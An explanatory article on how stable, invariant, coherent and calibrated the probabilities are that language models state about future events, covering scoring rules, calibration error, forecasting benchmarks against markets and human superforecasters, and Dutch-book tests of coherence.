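# How stable and calibrated are the probabilities language models state about future events

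## What a stated probability is and how it is scored

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next piece is and adding one. People ask these models about future events, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates or who will win a championship. When asked how likely an event is, a model usually answers with a number such as 65%, which is its stated probability. Anyone who wants to act on that number needs to know whether the model would give the same one if asked again or asked differently, and whether events it rates at 65% happen about 65% of the time.

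How stable and calibrated a stated probability is depends a good deal on what sort of system produced it. A bare model answers from what it learned in training. A forecasting agent is a language model with search, tools and a fixed procedure, and its operators often run it several times and average the results. Findings about bare models may not hold for agents. Stability and calibration also depend on elicitation, which is the way someone asks for the probability, including the prompt, the answer format and the information supplied with the question.

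### How a model comes to write a number

The pieces of text are called tokens, and each may be a short word, part of a word or a group of digits. Suppose someone asks a model how likely the Bank of England is to cut its main interest rate at its next meeting. At the point in the answer where the number should go, the model might assign a probability of 0.5 to the token "70", 0.3 to "60" and 0.2 to "80". The software around the model then picks one. If it always picks the most likely token, the reader sees 70% every time. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, the reader sees 60% about three times in ten.

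The written number is one draw from a spread of candidates. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) instead averages all the candidates, weighting each number Pᵢ by its token probability wᵢ (ΣwᵢPᵢ / Σwᵢ), and computes a standard deviation with the same weights. In the Bank of England example, the average is 69% and the standard deviation is 7 percentage points. Some models write "70" as "7" followed by "0", so the probability of writing "70" is the probability of "7" times the probability of "0" after "7". *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) calculates the probabilities of two-digit answers this way, and counts "7" as seven only when the text stops there.

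Many forecasting prompts ask for an argument before the number. For example, one prompt in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) requests detailed reasoning and then a probability between 0 and 1. The number then depends on the sampled reasoning, and its token probabilities show only the uncertainty that remains after that reasoning. This remaining uncertainty can be small. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) measured it in two OpenAI models that reasoned step by step about everyday situations, and found less entropy in the first token of the number than in a fair coin flip (one bit). If repeated runs scatter more widely than that, the scatter came from the reasoning.

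### Why the next-word probability is something else

A token probability measures how likely a model is to write a given word, so it can't stand in for the model's stated estimate of how likely an event is. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) told GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin and report only the result. Each model wrote "heads" ten times out of ten, with a token probability of about 1.0, and adding the word "fair" to the prompt barely changed that probability. Yet both models could state the correct odds when they explained the task in words.

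Counting how often a model gives each answer over many runs does not recover its stated probabilities. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports a test of Llama-3.3-70B on departures from one airport. Across 300 requests for a single destination, the model gave two different airports, but its response to one request for a distribution over destinations included 35.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a credence, which is how strongly someone believes a proposition, from a next-token probability, which is how likely a token is to come next in a text. The paper proposes calculating a model's credence by asking it "Is it the case that p?", adding up the probability of every continuation that amounts to yes, and dividing by the total for yes and no together. If yes gets 0.45, no gets 0.15 and evasions get the rest,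 the credence is 0.75. The same model might not write 75% when asked for a percentage, so researchers who want both quantities have to collect both, as *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) does on forecasting questions.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that the confidence a model states reflects an internal signal, at least for trivia. Working mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B, the researchers found this signal at the line break just after the model's answer, before any request for a rating appeared. When they took the internal state at that position from a low-confidence question and put it into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The signal also explained variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

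A model's stated confidence can still fail to reflect a signal inside the network. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), which studies the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, describes stated confidence as systematically uninformative, while a measure built from token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better. Both papers concern confidence in an answer the model has just given. It is less clear what happens inside a model when nobody knows the answer yet.

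### Where the practice came from

Asking models for numerical confidence became a research topic in 2022. In May, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic examples to write a confidence such as "61%" after each answer (*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*). On new questions with several correct answers, the written numbers had a lower squared error than numbers derived from token probabilities (22.0 against 37.4, in percentage terms), but on multiplication and division they had a higher one (15.5 against 10.4).

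Two months later, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model one of its own answers and directly read the probability it assigned to the word "True". They also found large models well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Models trained further on human ratings, as chat products are, looked miscalibrated until the researchers applied a simple correction.

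*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, May 2023) compared the confidence that chat models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, stated in writing with answer probabilities estimated from ten samples per question. The written confidence was usually better calibrated, often with about half the calibration error. All three papers used questions that already had answers, so a model was calibrated if its numbers matched how often it was right. Forecasting applies the same technique to events whose outcomes nobody can look up yet.

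### Scoring a forecast

Meteorologists were scoring probabilities long before language models existed. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* that accuracy alone is not enough, because future events are partly random. Suppose an event has a true chance of 60%, and one forecaster says 0.6 while another says 1.0. Both favour yes, so both would be right 60% of the time and have the same accuracy, even though only the first gave the correct probability.

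*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score that most forecasting research still uses. For one yes-or-no event, the Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Its main virtue is that it rewards honesty. Let q be the chance the forecaster really believes in and p the number the forecaster states. The score the forecaster should expect is

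q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not contain p, so the forecaster cannot change it. The other term reaches its minimum, zero, when p equals q. For the 60% event, a forecaster who says 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24, and one who says 1.0 has an expected score of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40.

A score with this property is called strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier with first looking for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest, and McCarthy with clearly stating the general condition in 1956. Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and o, the honest forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.48 and the one who says 1.0 would expect 0.40, so exaggerating would lower the expected penalty.

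However, a proper scoring rule favors honest probabilities only on average. On any single event with a 60% chance of happening, a forecaster who exaggerates to 100% has a 60% chance of scoring better than one who states 60%, with a score of 0 against 0.16. Detecting the exaggeration therefore takes many events.

The logarithmic score, which Waghmare and Ziegel trace to Good in 1952, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is also strictly proper. For the 60% event, using natural logarithms, a stated probability of 0.6 has an expected score of about 0.67. A stated probability of 1.0 has an infinite expected score, because 40% of the time the forecaster will have given zero probability to what happened. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) describes this as a practical drawback, and it is a serious one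 for any forecaster that often states 0% or 100%.

The logarithmic score is also closely tied to how language models learn, and *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) notes its wide use in language modelling. There it scores predictions of the next token in a text, so a model can score very well and still have no particular skill at forecasting interest rates.

Any two strictly proper scores give the true probability the best expected score, but they can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better. Suppose an event has a 5% chance, and one person says 0% while another says 35%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.05 and about 0.14, and since lower is better, the Brier score favours the person who said 0%. The logarithmic score favours the person who said 35%, because it gives a forecast of 0% an infinite penalty if the event happens.

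### What a Brier score contains

A single Brier score mixes up several things, and a decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 pulls them apart. Group the N forecasts by the number stated. In group k, let nₖ be the number of forecasts, pₖ the stated probability and oₖ the share of events that happened. Let ō be the share that happened overall, which is the base rate. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

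where reliability is (1/N) Σnₖ(pₖ − oₖ)², resolution is (1/N) Σnₖ(oₖ − ō)² and uncertainty is ō(1 − ō). The name "reliability" is unlucky, since a high value is bad: it measures how far the stated numbers lie from the observed frequencies. Resolution measures how well the forecasts sort events that happen from events that do not. Uncertainty belongs to the questions, and no forecaster can change it.

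Suppose a forecaster gives five events an 80% chance, and three happen, and gives five others a 20% chance, and one happens. Four of the ten events happen, so the base rate is 0.4 and uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The 20% forecasts match the observed frequency and the 80% forecasts are 20 points too high, so reliability is (5 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.02. Each group's observed frequency is 20 points from the base rate, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. The Brier score is therefore 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22, the same as the average of the ten squared errors.

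Now compare someone who says 40% for all ten.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 80% for five events, 20% for five | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Says 40% for every event | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Says 60% and 20% for the same two groups | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The forecaster who always says 40% is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 40% of the events happened. But those forecasts don't help anyone decide which of the ten events to prepare for. The last row shows the first forecaster with every 80% lowered to 60%. This is a simple case of recalibration, which means adjusting stated probabilities by a formula fitted to past results. Recalibration can remove a reliability error, but it cannot add resolution that the original forecasts lacked.

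Always stating the base rate is harder to beat than it sounds. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models, without search or added context, on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On the questions that resolved after mid-2025, stating the base rate every time earned a Brier score of 0.216. Four Claude models from 2025 did better, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192, but the smallest model tested, Qwen2.5-7B, did worse at 0.234. The baseline had an advantage because it used the base rate of the test questions themselves, which no real forecaster knows in advance. Even so, a score of 0.19 is much less impressive compared with 0.216 than with 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

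### Calibration error and its traps

Researchers show calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort forecasts into bins by stated probability, then plot the average stated probability in each bin against the share of its events that happened. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, with each bin weighted by its number of forecasts. In the ten-forecast example, the first forecaster has an ECE of 0.10 and the one who always says 40% has an ECE of zero. ECE therefore ranks the uninformative forecaster higher, unlike the Brier score. Lin and colleagues note that their version of ECE is not a proper scoring rule.

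Papers define ECE differently. Kadavath and colleagues average absolute gaps over ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each, while Tian and colleagues describe theirs as an average of squared gaps. ECEs from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even when the models and questions match.

Bins can also hide errors. If seven of ten forecasts of 60% come true, and six of ten forecasts of 70% do, each group is off by ten points. But if all twenty forecasts share one bin, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 65%, so the ECE is zero.

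Choosing between bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of forecasts is harder for language models because their stated probabilities cluster. Jhang cites Xiong and colleagues (2024), who found that stated confidence mostly falls between 80% and 100% and mostly on multiples of five. Some equal-width bins are then nearly empty, while bins with equal numbers of forecasts may have to split a block of identical 80% forecasts arbitrarily. The prompt in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asks for four decimal places, but extra digits don't prove that the model's judgment is more precise.

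Narrower bins expose more errors but hold fewer forecasts, so chance affects each bin more. A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is exactly right, but the share of heads will still differ from 50% by an average of 12 percentage points over ten flips and 4 points over a hundred. ECE counts every gap as positive, so these chance gaps don't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with ten such forecasts in each bin will typically have an ECE of about 0.12. Small differences in ECE between models on a few hundred questions can easily be due to chance alone.

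### Stability, invariance, coherence and calibration

A model's probabilities are unstable if they change when it is asked the same question again in exactly the same words. For example, it might put the chance of a rate cut at the Bank of England's next meeting at 62% the first time and 71% the second. Invariance means that the probability stays the same when the question changes in ways that should not matter. A model lacks invariance if it answers 62% when the question mentions "a cut" and 75% when it mentions "lower borrowing costs for families", even though both questions define the event identically.

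Coherence means that answers to related questions are consistent with each other. A 62% chance of a rate cut is inconsistent with a 55% chance of no cut, and a 62% chance of a cut at the next meeting is inconsistent with a 50% chance of at least one cut this year. A forecaster with incoherent probabilities is vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets at the forecaster's own odds on which the forecaster loses money whatever happens.

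These tests can all be run before the Bank announces its decision. Measuring calibration requires the outcome of that decision and of many other questions, because one outcome cannot show whether 62% was right.

In experiments, instability can look like a failure of invariance or coherence. An unstable model will give different probabilities for two wordings even if the wording has no effect, so a fair test of invariance repeats each wording and compares the averages. Similarly, if a model states 62% for a cut in one run and 45% for no cut in another, the total may exceed 100% only because of instability. Instability also worsens the expected Brier score, because random scatter around a forecaster's average adds its variance to the score. The 7-point spread in the earlier example adds about 0.005.

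The four properties are nonetheless separate, since a forecaster could have any one of them and lack the other three.

Stability alone is the easiest property to achieve. Suppose a clerk has a ledger with a random number beside every possible string of words, and answers each question by reading out its entry. The same question always gets the same answer, but changing a comma changes the answer. The entries for "cut" and "no cut" are unrelated to each other, and all the numbers are unrelated to what happens.

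If the clerk replaces the ledger with a wheel marked from 0 to 100 and spins it again for each answer without reading the question, the wording cannot affect the result. The clerk's probabilities are then invariant to wording but have none of the other properties.

Probabilities can be coherent without being stable or based on facts. Suppose a novelist answers lists of questions about the economy without using any information about the real one. For each visitor, she makes up a new story based on how the first question is phrased, then answers the whole list from that story. Her probabilities are consistent within a visit, such as 90% for a cut and 10% for no cut, but on the next visit they may be 20% and 80%.

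A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still give inconsistent answers. Suppose an analyst only sometimes studies the evidence, and does so more often when the question is politely worded. When she has studied it, she says 90% or 10%, and events happen at those rates. When she hasn't, she says 50%. If every question in the pool appears alongside its negation, exactly half resolve yes, so her 50% is also right and her calibration is perfect. Yet she may say 90% for a cut in the morning and 50% for the same cut in the afternoon. If a colleague then curtly asks her for the chance of no cut, she will say 50% again, and that answer and the morning's add up to 140% instead of 100%.

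## The case that the numbers can be relied on

People who rely on stated probabilities argue that the leading models now have a fair amount of stability, invariance, coherence and calibration, although in theory a model could have some of these without the others. Yang and colleagues made an early and detailed version of this argument in October 2025, when they presented a forecasting benchmark called Prophet Arena.

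### Forecasts scored against a betting exchange

Prophet Arena takes its questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events. A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 80 cents implies a probability of about 80%. One event can contain many yes-or-no markets, such as one for each team in "Who will win the NBA championship?" The paper covers 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025, with 72,136 markets in total. The models made their forecasts before the outcomes existed, so they could not have learned the answers in training.

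A search agent running on GPT-4o collected recent news about each event, and every model received the same news and the current Kalshi prices. The researchers scored the models and the prices on the same events. They left out forecasts from the last three hours before resolution, when fresh news matters more than reasoning. In the table, "return" is the average payout per $1 bet on a model's forecasts.

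| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Return on $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.943 |
| o3 | 0.188 | 0.030 | 0.959 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 0.909 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 0.805 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 0.165 | 0.884 |
| Kalshi prices | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.899 |

GPT-5's lead over the prices in Brier score is smaller than the margin of error (0.006 for each), so the two effectively tied. The models did better on calibration, with 18 of the 23 model configurations having a lower ECE than the prices, although the paper gives no margin of error for ECE. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest ECE, and when it stated a probability below 10% or above 90%, it was almost always right. However, DeepSeek-R1 scored worse than someone who always says 50%.

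Yang and colleagues argue that calibration matters most to people who can't afford a ruinous loss. Suppose one forecaster always says 0% or 100% and is wrong once in a hundred times. This forecaster's Brier score is an excellent 0.01, but an investor who stakes everything on each forecast will eventually lose everything. Another forecaster says 67% for three quarters of events, two thirds of which happen, and 0% for the rest, none of which happen. Their score is much worse, at 0.17, but the investor can see which bets are risky and divide the money accordingly.

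The models had a big advantage in this test because they were given the market prices. On a sample of 100 events, models given only the prices did almost as well as models given both prices and news, and models given neither did worst. A Brier score close to the market's is therefore not very surprising.

Copying the market prices can't explain why the models were better calibrated than the prices, but making a small adjustment to them could. If the gap between forecast and frequency were the same in every bin, the reliability part of the Brier score would be the ECE squared, or about 0.005 for the prices and 0.002 for GPT-5. The difference of 0.003 is as large as GPT-5's whole lead in Brier score. This rough calculation suggests that GPT-5 was no better than the market at separating events that happened from events that didn't.

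Sports also made up 76% of the events, with entertainment at 8% and politics at 7%. When the researchers cut sports to a quarter of a smaller sample of 152 events, GPT-5's lead over the market widened, with a Brier score of 0.128 against the market's 0.149. They report only Brier scores for this sample, so it is unclear whether the calibration result would also hold. KalshiBench, another benchmark drawn from the same exchange, found overconfidence in the models it tested.

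No model broke even under a rule that bet $1 on every market, taking whichever side the model's forecast implied was better value. The best result, from Claude Opus 4.1, was a return of 98 cents per dollar bet. The forecasts were therefore worth little to someone who could already see the price and wanted to trade on it. They could still have been well calibrated, since a forecast can match observed frequencies without adding any information to the price.

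### Rewording the prompt and checking the logic

Yang and colleagues also describe robustness to prompt changes and logical consistency as "largely mature" in most models. To test robustness, they ran five models on the sample of 100 events using the default prompt, a shorter one, a longer one and one rewritten by Grok 4. No model's Brier score varied by more than 0.010 across the four prompts. GPT-5's ECE stayed between 0.016 and 0.028 and Llama 4 Scout's between 0.134 and 0.167, so ECE differed far more between these two models than between prompts.

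Average scores can stay the same while individual forecasts move. If a model gives two events 80% and 60% under one prompt and 60% and 80% under another, and both events happen, its Brier score is 0.10 each time. However, the researchers also scored the average of the four forecasts, which makes it possible to work out how far apart the forecasts were. For any event,

average of the four squared errors = squared error of the average forecast + variance of the four forecasts.

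GPT-5's four Brier scores average 0.1615, and its averaged forecast scored 0.160. The difference, about 0.0015, is the variance among its forecasts, so they typically fall about 4 percentage points from their average. The same calculation gives about 4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and between 5 and 6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. Rounding in the published scores could shift each figure by a point or two.

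A spread of 4 to 6 points is small enough for many purposes, and it includes random variation between runs as well as any effect of the prompt. But that is a typical figure, and a few forecasts could have moved much further. The alternative prompts changed the length and style of the default but kept its key instructions, so the test did not measure how the models respond to loaded or misleading wording.

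In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers asked each model for the probability of yes and, separately, for the probability of no, then averaged the first with 100% minus the second. This would change nothing if a model's two answers always added up to 100%, but it lowered the ECE of four of the five models, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 0.046 to 0.028. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models tend to be overconfident that events will happen.

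The researchers also asked each model the same questions ten times for a plain yes or no, and used the share of yes answers as the forecast. Stated probabilities were clearly better for all five models. GPT-5's Brier score worsened from 0.165 with stated probabilities to 0.239 with the share of yes answers, and the other four models' scores also got much worse.

The logic tests used two kinds of related markets. In the first kind, one outcome implies another. For example, if bitcoin is above $220,000 at the end of 2026, it is also above $200,000, so the higher threshold should never get the higher probability. GPT-5 with high reasoning ordered these pairs acceptably 99.9% of the time, and Grok-3-Mini had the lowest score, 90.1%. In the second kind, exactly one of several outcomes must happen, such as one team winning a championship. Every model's probabilities added up to 100%, within a small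 tolerance, for more than 99% of these events.

These scores are high, but the problem was an easy version, because each model forecast all the outcomes of a single event from the same material. The tests don't show whether forecasts would still fit together if they were requested on different days or in differently worded questions. High scores on these tests are also weak evidence of accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 had the best score for making exclusive outcomes add up to 100%, but the worst Brier score and the worst ECE.

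### Agents against the best human forecasters

By mid-2026, the strongest evidence that these probabilities can be relied on came from forecasting agents. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy.

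The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each and filters the results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyzes their reasoning to produce the final number. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it, because a test can miss a real difference.

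ForecastBench has two types of question. Dataset questions come from templates applied to sources such as economic statistics and share prices, which suit a system that can quickly look up a lot of data. Market questions come from forecasting platforms and, in the Institute's view, more often require judgment about one-off events. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

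The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. It acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall of 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the importance of the market questions. Its examples include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the argument, but it also points out that a system that can see a market's forecast may just repeat it, a problem that affects Prophet Arena. Dominus (2026) checked ForecastBench's results as of August 11 and found that 442 forecasters had done worse on market questions than the price they were given. With 527 forecasters tested, none had beaten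 the price by more than chance could explain. The superforecasters hadn't either, so the finding doesn't by itself undermine parity between them and the models, but it leaves open how much either group added to the price.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids both problems by having professionals and bots answer the same new questions at about the same time and hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935).

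To see how small that is, consider how Metaculus scores a question that resolves yes. The bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

A score of −0.26 means that when the professionals gave the actual outcome a 70% probability, the bots gave it about 69.8%. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots' average score was −20.03, equivalent to giving the outcome about 57% when the professionals gave it 70%. By spring 2026 the average had risen to −1.25. But the samples are small. The spring comparison used 99 questions, and its margin of error ran from a lead of almost 5 points for the professionals to a lead of more than 2 points for the bots.

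The scores are some evidence that the agents are not badly overconfident. On a logarithmic score like the one Metaculus uses, a badly overconfident team could tie with the professionals only if it were much better at telling which events would happen, or if the professionals were badly calibrated too. However, ranks and points differences don't measure calibration directly, and the Institute's announcement contains no calibration curve.

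The results have changed some minds. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) concludes that agents are now close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models could not compete with them. His main argument is that people use intuition partly because proper research takes too long, whereas an agent can do in half an hour what would take him a week. One agent read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. De Neufville works with Preseen, the company that makes that agent. He says that agents sometimes misapply probability and are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

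### Calibration at the World Cup

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) tested calibration more directly, using the 2026 football World Cup. It collected forecasts from seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, before each of the 104 matches. The models gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win after 90 minutes. They forecast each match at three different times, with and without web search, and with two versions of the prompt, for 8,736 forecasts in total.

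The models' stated probabilities broadly matched how often the events happened. Several probability ranges were off, but the models were not consistently overconfident or underconfident. This held both with and without web search.

Each curve used the average forecast of all seven models, which could look better calibrated than any one of them. The difference is probably small here, because the models' probabilities were very similar (an average correlation of 0.943) and averaging barely improved the Brier score. The small number of matches is a bigger limitation. With three outcomes per match, there are 312 probabilities to check. If they were spread evenly over ten bins, the bin around 50% would typically be off by about 7 points by chance. The test could therefore rule out severe overconfidence, but not moderate overconfidence.

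The models were also competitive with bookmakers. Scores in this study are the sum of the squared errors for all three outcomes, so giving each outcome a probability of one third scores 0.667. Gemini 3.1 Pro, forecasting with web search two hours before kickoff, scored 0.497, and the bookmakers' final odds, adjusted to remove their profit margin, scored 0.498. As in Prophet Arena, some of the models' success may come from other people's forecasts, since explanations written with web search mentioned markets or odds 60 percentage points more often than those written without it.

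Accuracy did not detectably differ between asking the models to predict the score of the match before giving probabilities and asking for the probabilities first. The average Brier score differed by 0.0008. Asking for probabilities first raised the share of drawn scores they predicted by about 4 percentage points, but changed the average probability they gave to a draw by only 0.2 points.

### One belief behind many answers

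Another reason to trust the numbers would be that they fit the rest of a model's behaviour. If a model gives an event a 60% chance but then acts as though it were unlikely, it is hard to know whether to rely on the number or the behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one hidden number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, can explain its answers to many different requests.

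The study used three kinds of problem: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. It included 500 cases of each kind, with 16 requests to the model about each case. Some requests were for a probability, some for a choice from a scale and others for a decision. The decision requests were framed in different ways that should be equivalent. For example, the model might be told that it should order a test if the risk of disease is above one third, that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it can bet on the disease at odds of 2 to 1.

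The statistical method treats every answer as a noisy reading of the hidden belief, z, which lies between 0 and 1. When the request is for a probability, the method assumes that the answers scatter around z itself. When it is for a yes-or-no decision, the chance of a yes depends on z through

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β ln(z / (1 − z)),

where P is the chance of a yes. The ratio −α/β determines the belief at which yes and no become equally likely, and a larger β means a sharper switch between them. Suppose that α is 2.08 and β is 3. A model with a belief of one third then orders the test half the time, one with a belief of 50% orders it 89% of the time, and one with a belief of 20% orders it 11% of the time.

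Smolin and Wilder estimated α, β and the other parameters from one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred z from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the rest. In one version they predicted decisions from answers about probability, and in another they did the reverse. If a model's answers had no common basis, these predictions would fail.

For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. In the strongest models, the method could even predict decisions for a type of wording or a kind of problem that was new to it. Weaker models were much less predictable.

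The researchers also found that a stated probability is a relatively good measure of the inferred belief, especially in the most capable models. People who favour relying on the numbers can use this finding to answer critics who point to contradictions between a model's answers. Human answers also vary with how a question is asked, and a contradiction between two noisy answers does not prove that no belief lies behind them. Such contradictions were also much less common in the most capable models.

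However, a model can be consistent and wrong. If it overestimated every patient's risk by the same amount and acted on the inflated figure, this method would still find a single belief that explained its behaviour. The cases also had answers that already existed, unlike forecasts. And when the researchers let a model reason for a while and then continued the same reasoning several times, its beliefs changed meaningfully along the way. Someone who asks twice may therefore get two different numbers, even if each accurately reflects the model's belief at the end of that run.

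### How far the case extends to bare models

The results in which AI matches the best human forecasters come from agents, usually several combined. The bot team in the Metaculus comparison combines the forecasts of ten bots chosen for their performance on other questions. Wilson found that adding more bots made the team worse, with a team of all 274 trailing the professionals by 12.08 points. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot.

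Metaculus' *FutureEval* also ranks major models that all use the same prompt, which comes closer to comparing the models themselves. Even Metaculus' own entries in its bot tournaments generally search the internet, answer five times and submit a combined forecast, so their results don't depend on the model alone. The best of these entries came 2nd out of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025, 14th out of 134 that fall and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, as other developers' agents pulled ahead.

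Supporters of the favourable view disagree about how far the extra machinery puts agents ahead of the underlying models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, cited an estimate of nine months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, put the gap at about six months in November and predicted that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude would match top human forecasters by the end of the year. He limits the claim to traditional forecasting questions and lists conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another, among the abilities still to be tested.

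The World Cup offers the cleanest comparison of models with and without web search. A day before kickoff, models without search had an average Brier score of 0.535, against 0.512 with it and 0.667 for treating all three outcomes as equally likely. Most of the advantage that models with search had over guessing therefore came from what they had learned in training. This is encouraging for someone who asks a chatbot about a football match without search, but it is weaker support for relying on a single answer about a new political crisis, because the model may know nothing of the events that led to it.

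## The case that the numbers do not form one coherent view

Smolin and Wilder looked for one belief behind a model's many answers and allowed each answer to be noisy. Critics apply a stricter test, checking whether one forecaster could consistently hold all the probabilities a model states for several related events. Many models fail when each question is asked in a separate conversation, as it would be if different users were asking.

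### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose a model gives a 62% chance that the Bank of England will cut rates at its next meeting and, in another conversation, a 55% chance that it won't. With each probability as the price of a contract that pays £1 if the event happens, someone who sells both contracts collects £1.17 and pays out exactly £1, because the Bank either cuts rates or doesn't. The 17p profit is certain, so the two bets form a Dutch book.

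In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book can be made against stated probabilities if and only if they are incoherent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) sets out the theorem for any finite list of events. The stated probabilities are incoherent if no probability distribution over the possible outcomes gives every event its stated probability.

Half of the theorem is straightforward. If the prices all come from a single probability distribution, each contract's average payout under that distribution equals its price. Every combination of bets then has an average profit of zero, so no combination can make money in every outcome.

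It is harder to prove that whenever no probability distribution fits the stated probabilities, some combination of bets is certain to win. With n events, the stated probabilities are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. The coherent lists of probabilities form a solid shape with flat faces and no dents. If the model's point lies outside that shape, a flat surface can separate the two, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the amounts to bet on each event.

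Andrews points out that if no Dutch book exists, no further test of the same answers can find a contradiction. Checking only a few rules, such as whether the probabilities of yes and no add up to 100%, can miss a contradiction that involves other events. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* measures arbitrage only on selected kinds of related questions.

### Finding the largest sure profit

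In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, published in September 2026, Isaiah Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit staked. They begin by listing every outcome that the events can distinguish. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let bᵢ be the number of contracts the bettor buys on it, with a negative number for contracts sold. The bettor's profit in outcome j is

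Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

The bettor wants the lowest of these profits, t, to be as high as possible:

maximize t, subject to Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every outcome j, and Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The second condition caps the total stake, because otherwise doubling every bet would double the profit. The whole problem is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. The best t is zero if the probabilities are coherent and positive if they aren't.

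The largest guaranteed profit, t, also measures how far the answers are from being coherent. In the Bank of England example, selling half a contract of each kind guarantees a profit of 0.085. Lowering both probabilities by 8.5 percentage points, to 53.5% and 46.5%, removes the contradiction, and changing each by less would not. In general, a guaranteed profit of t means that at least one answer has to move by t or more to make the answers coherent.

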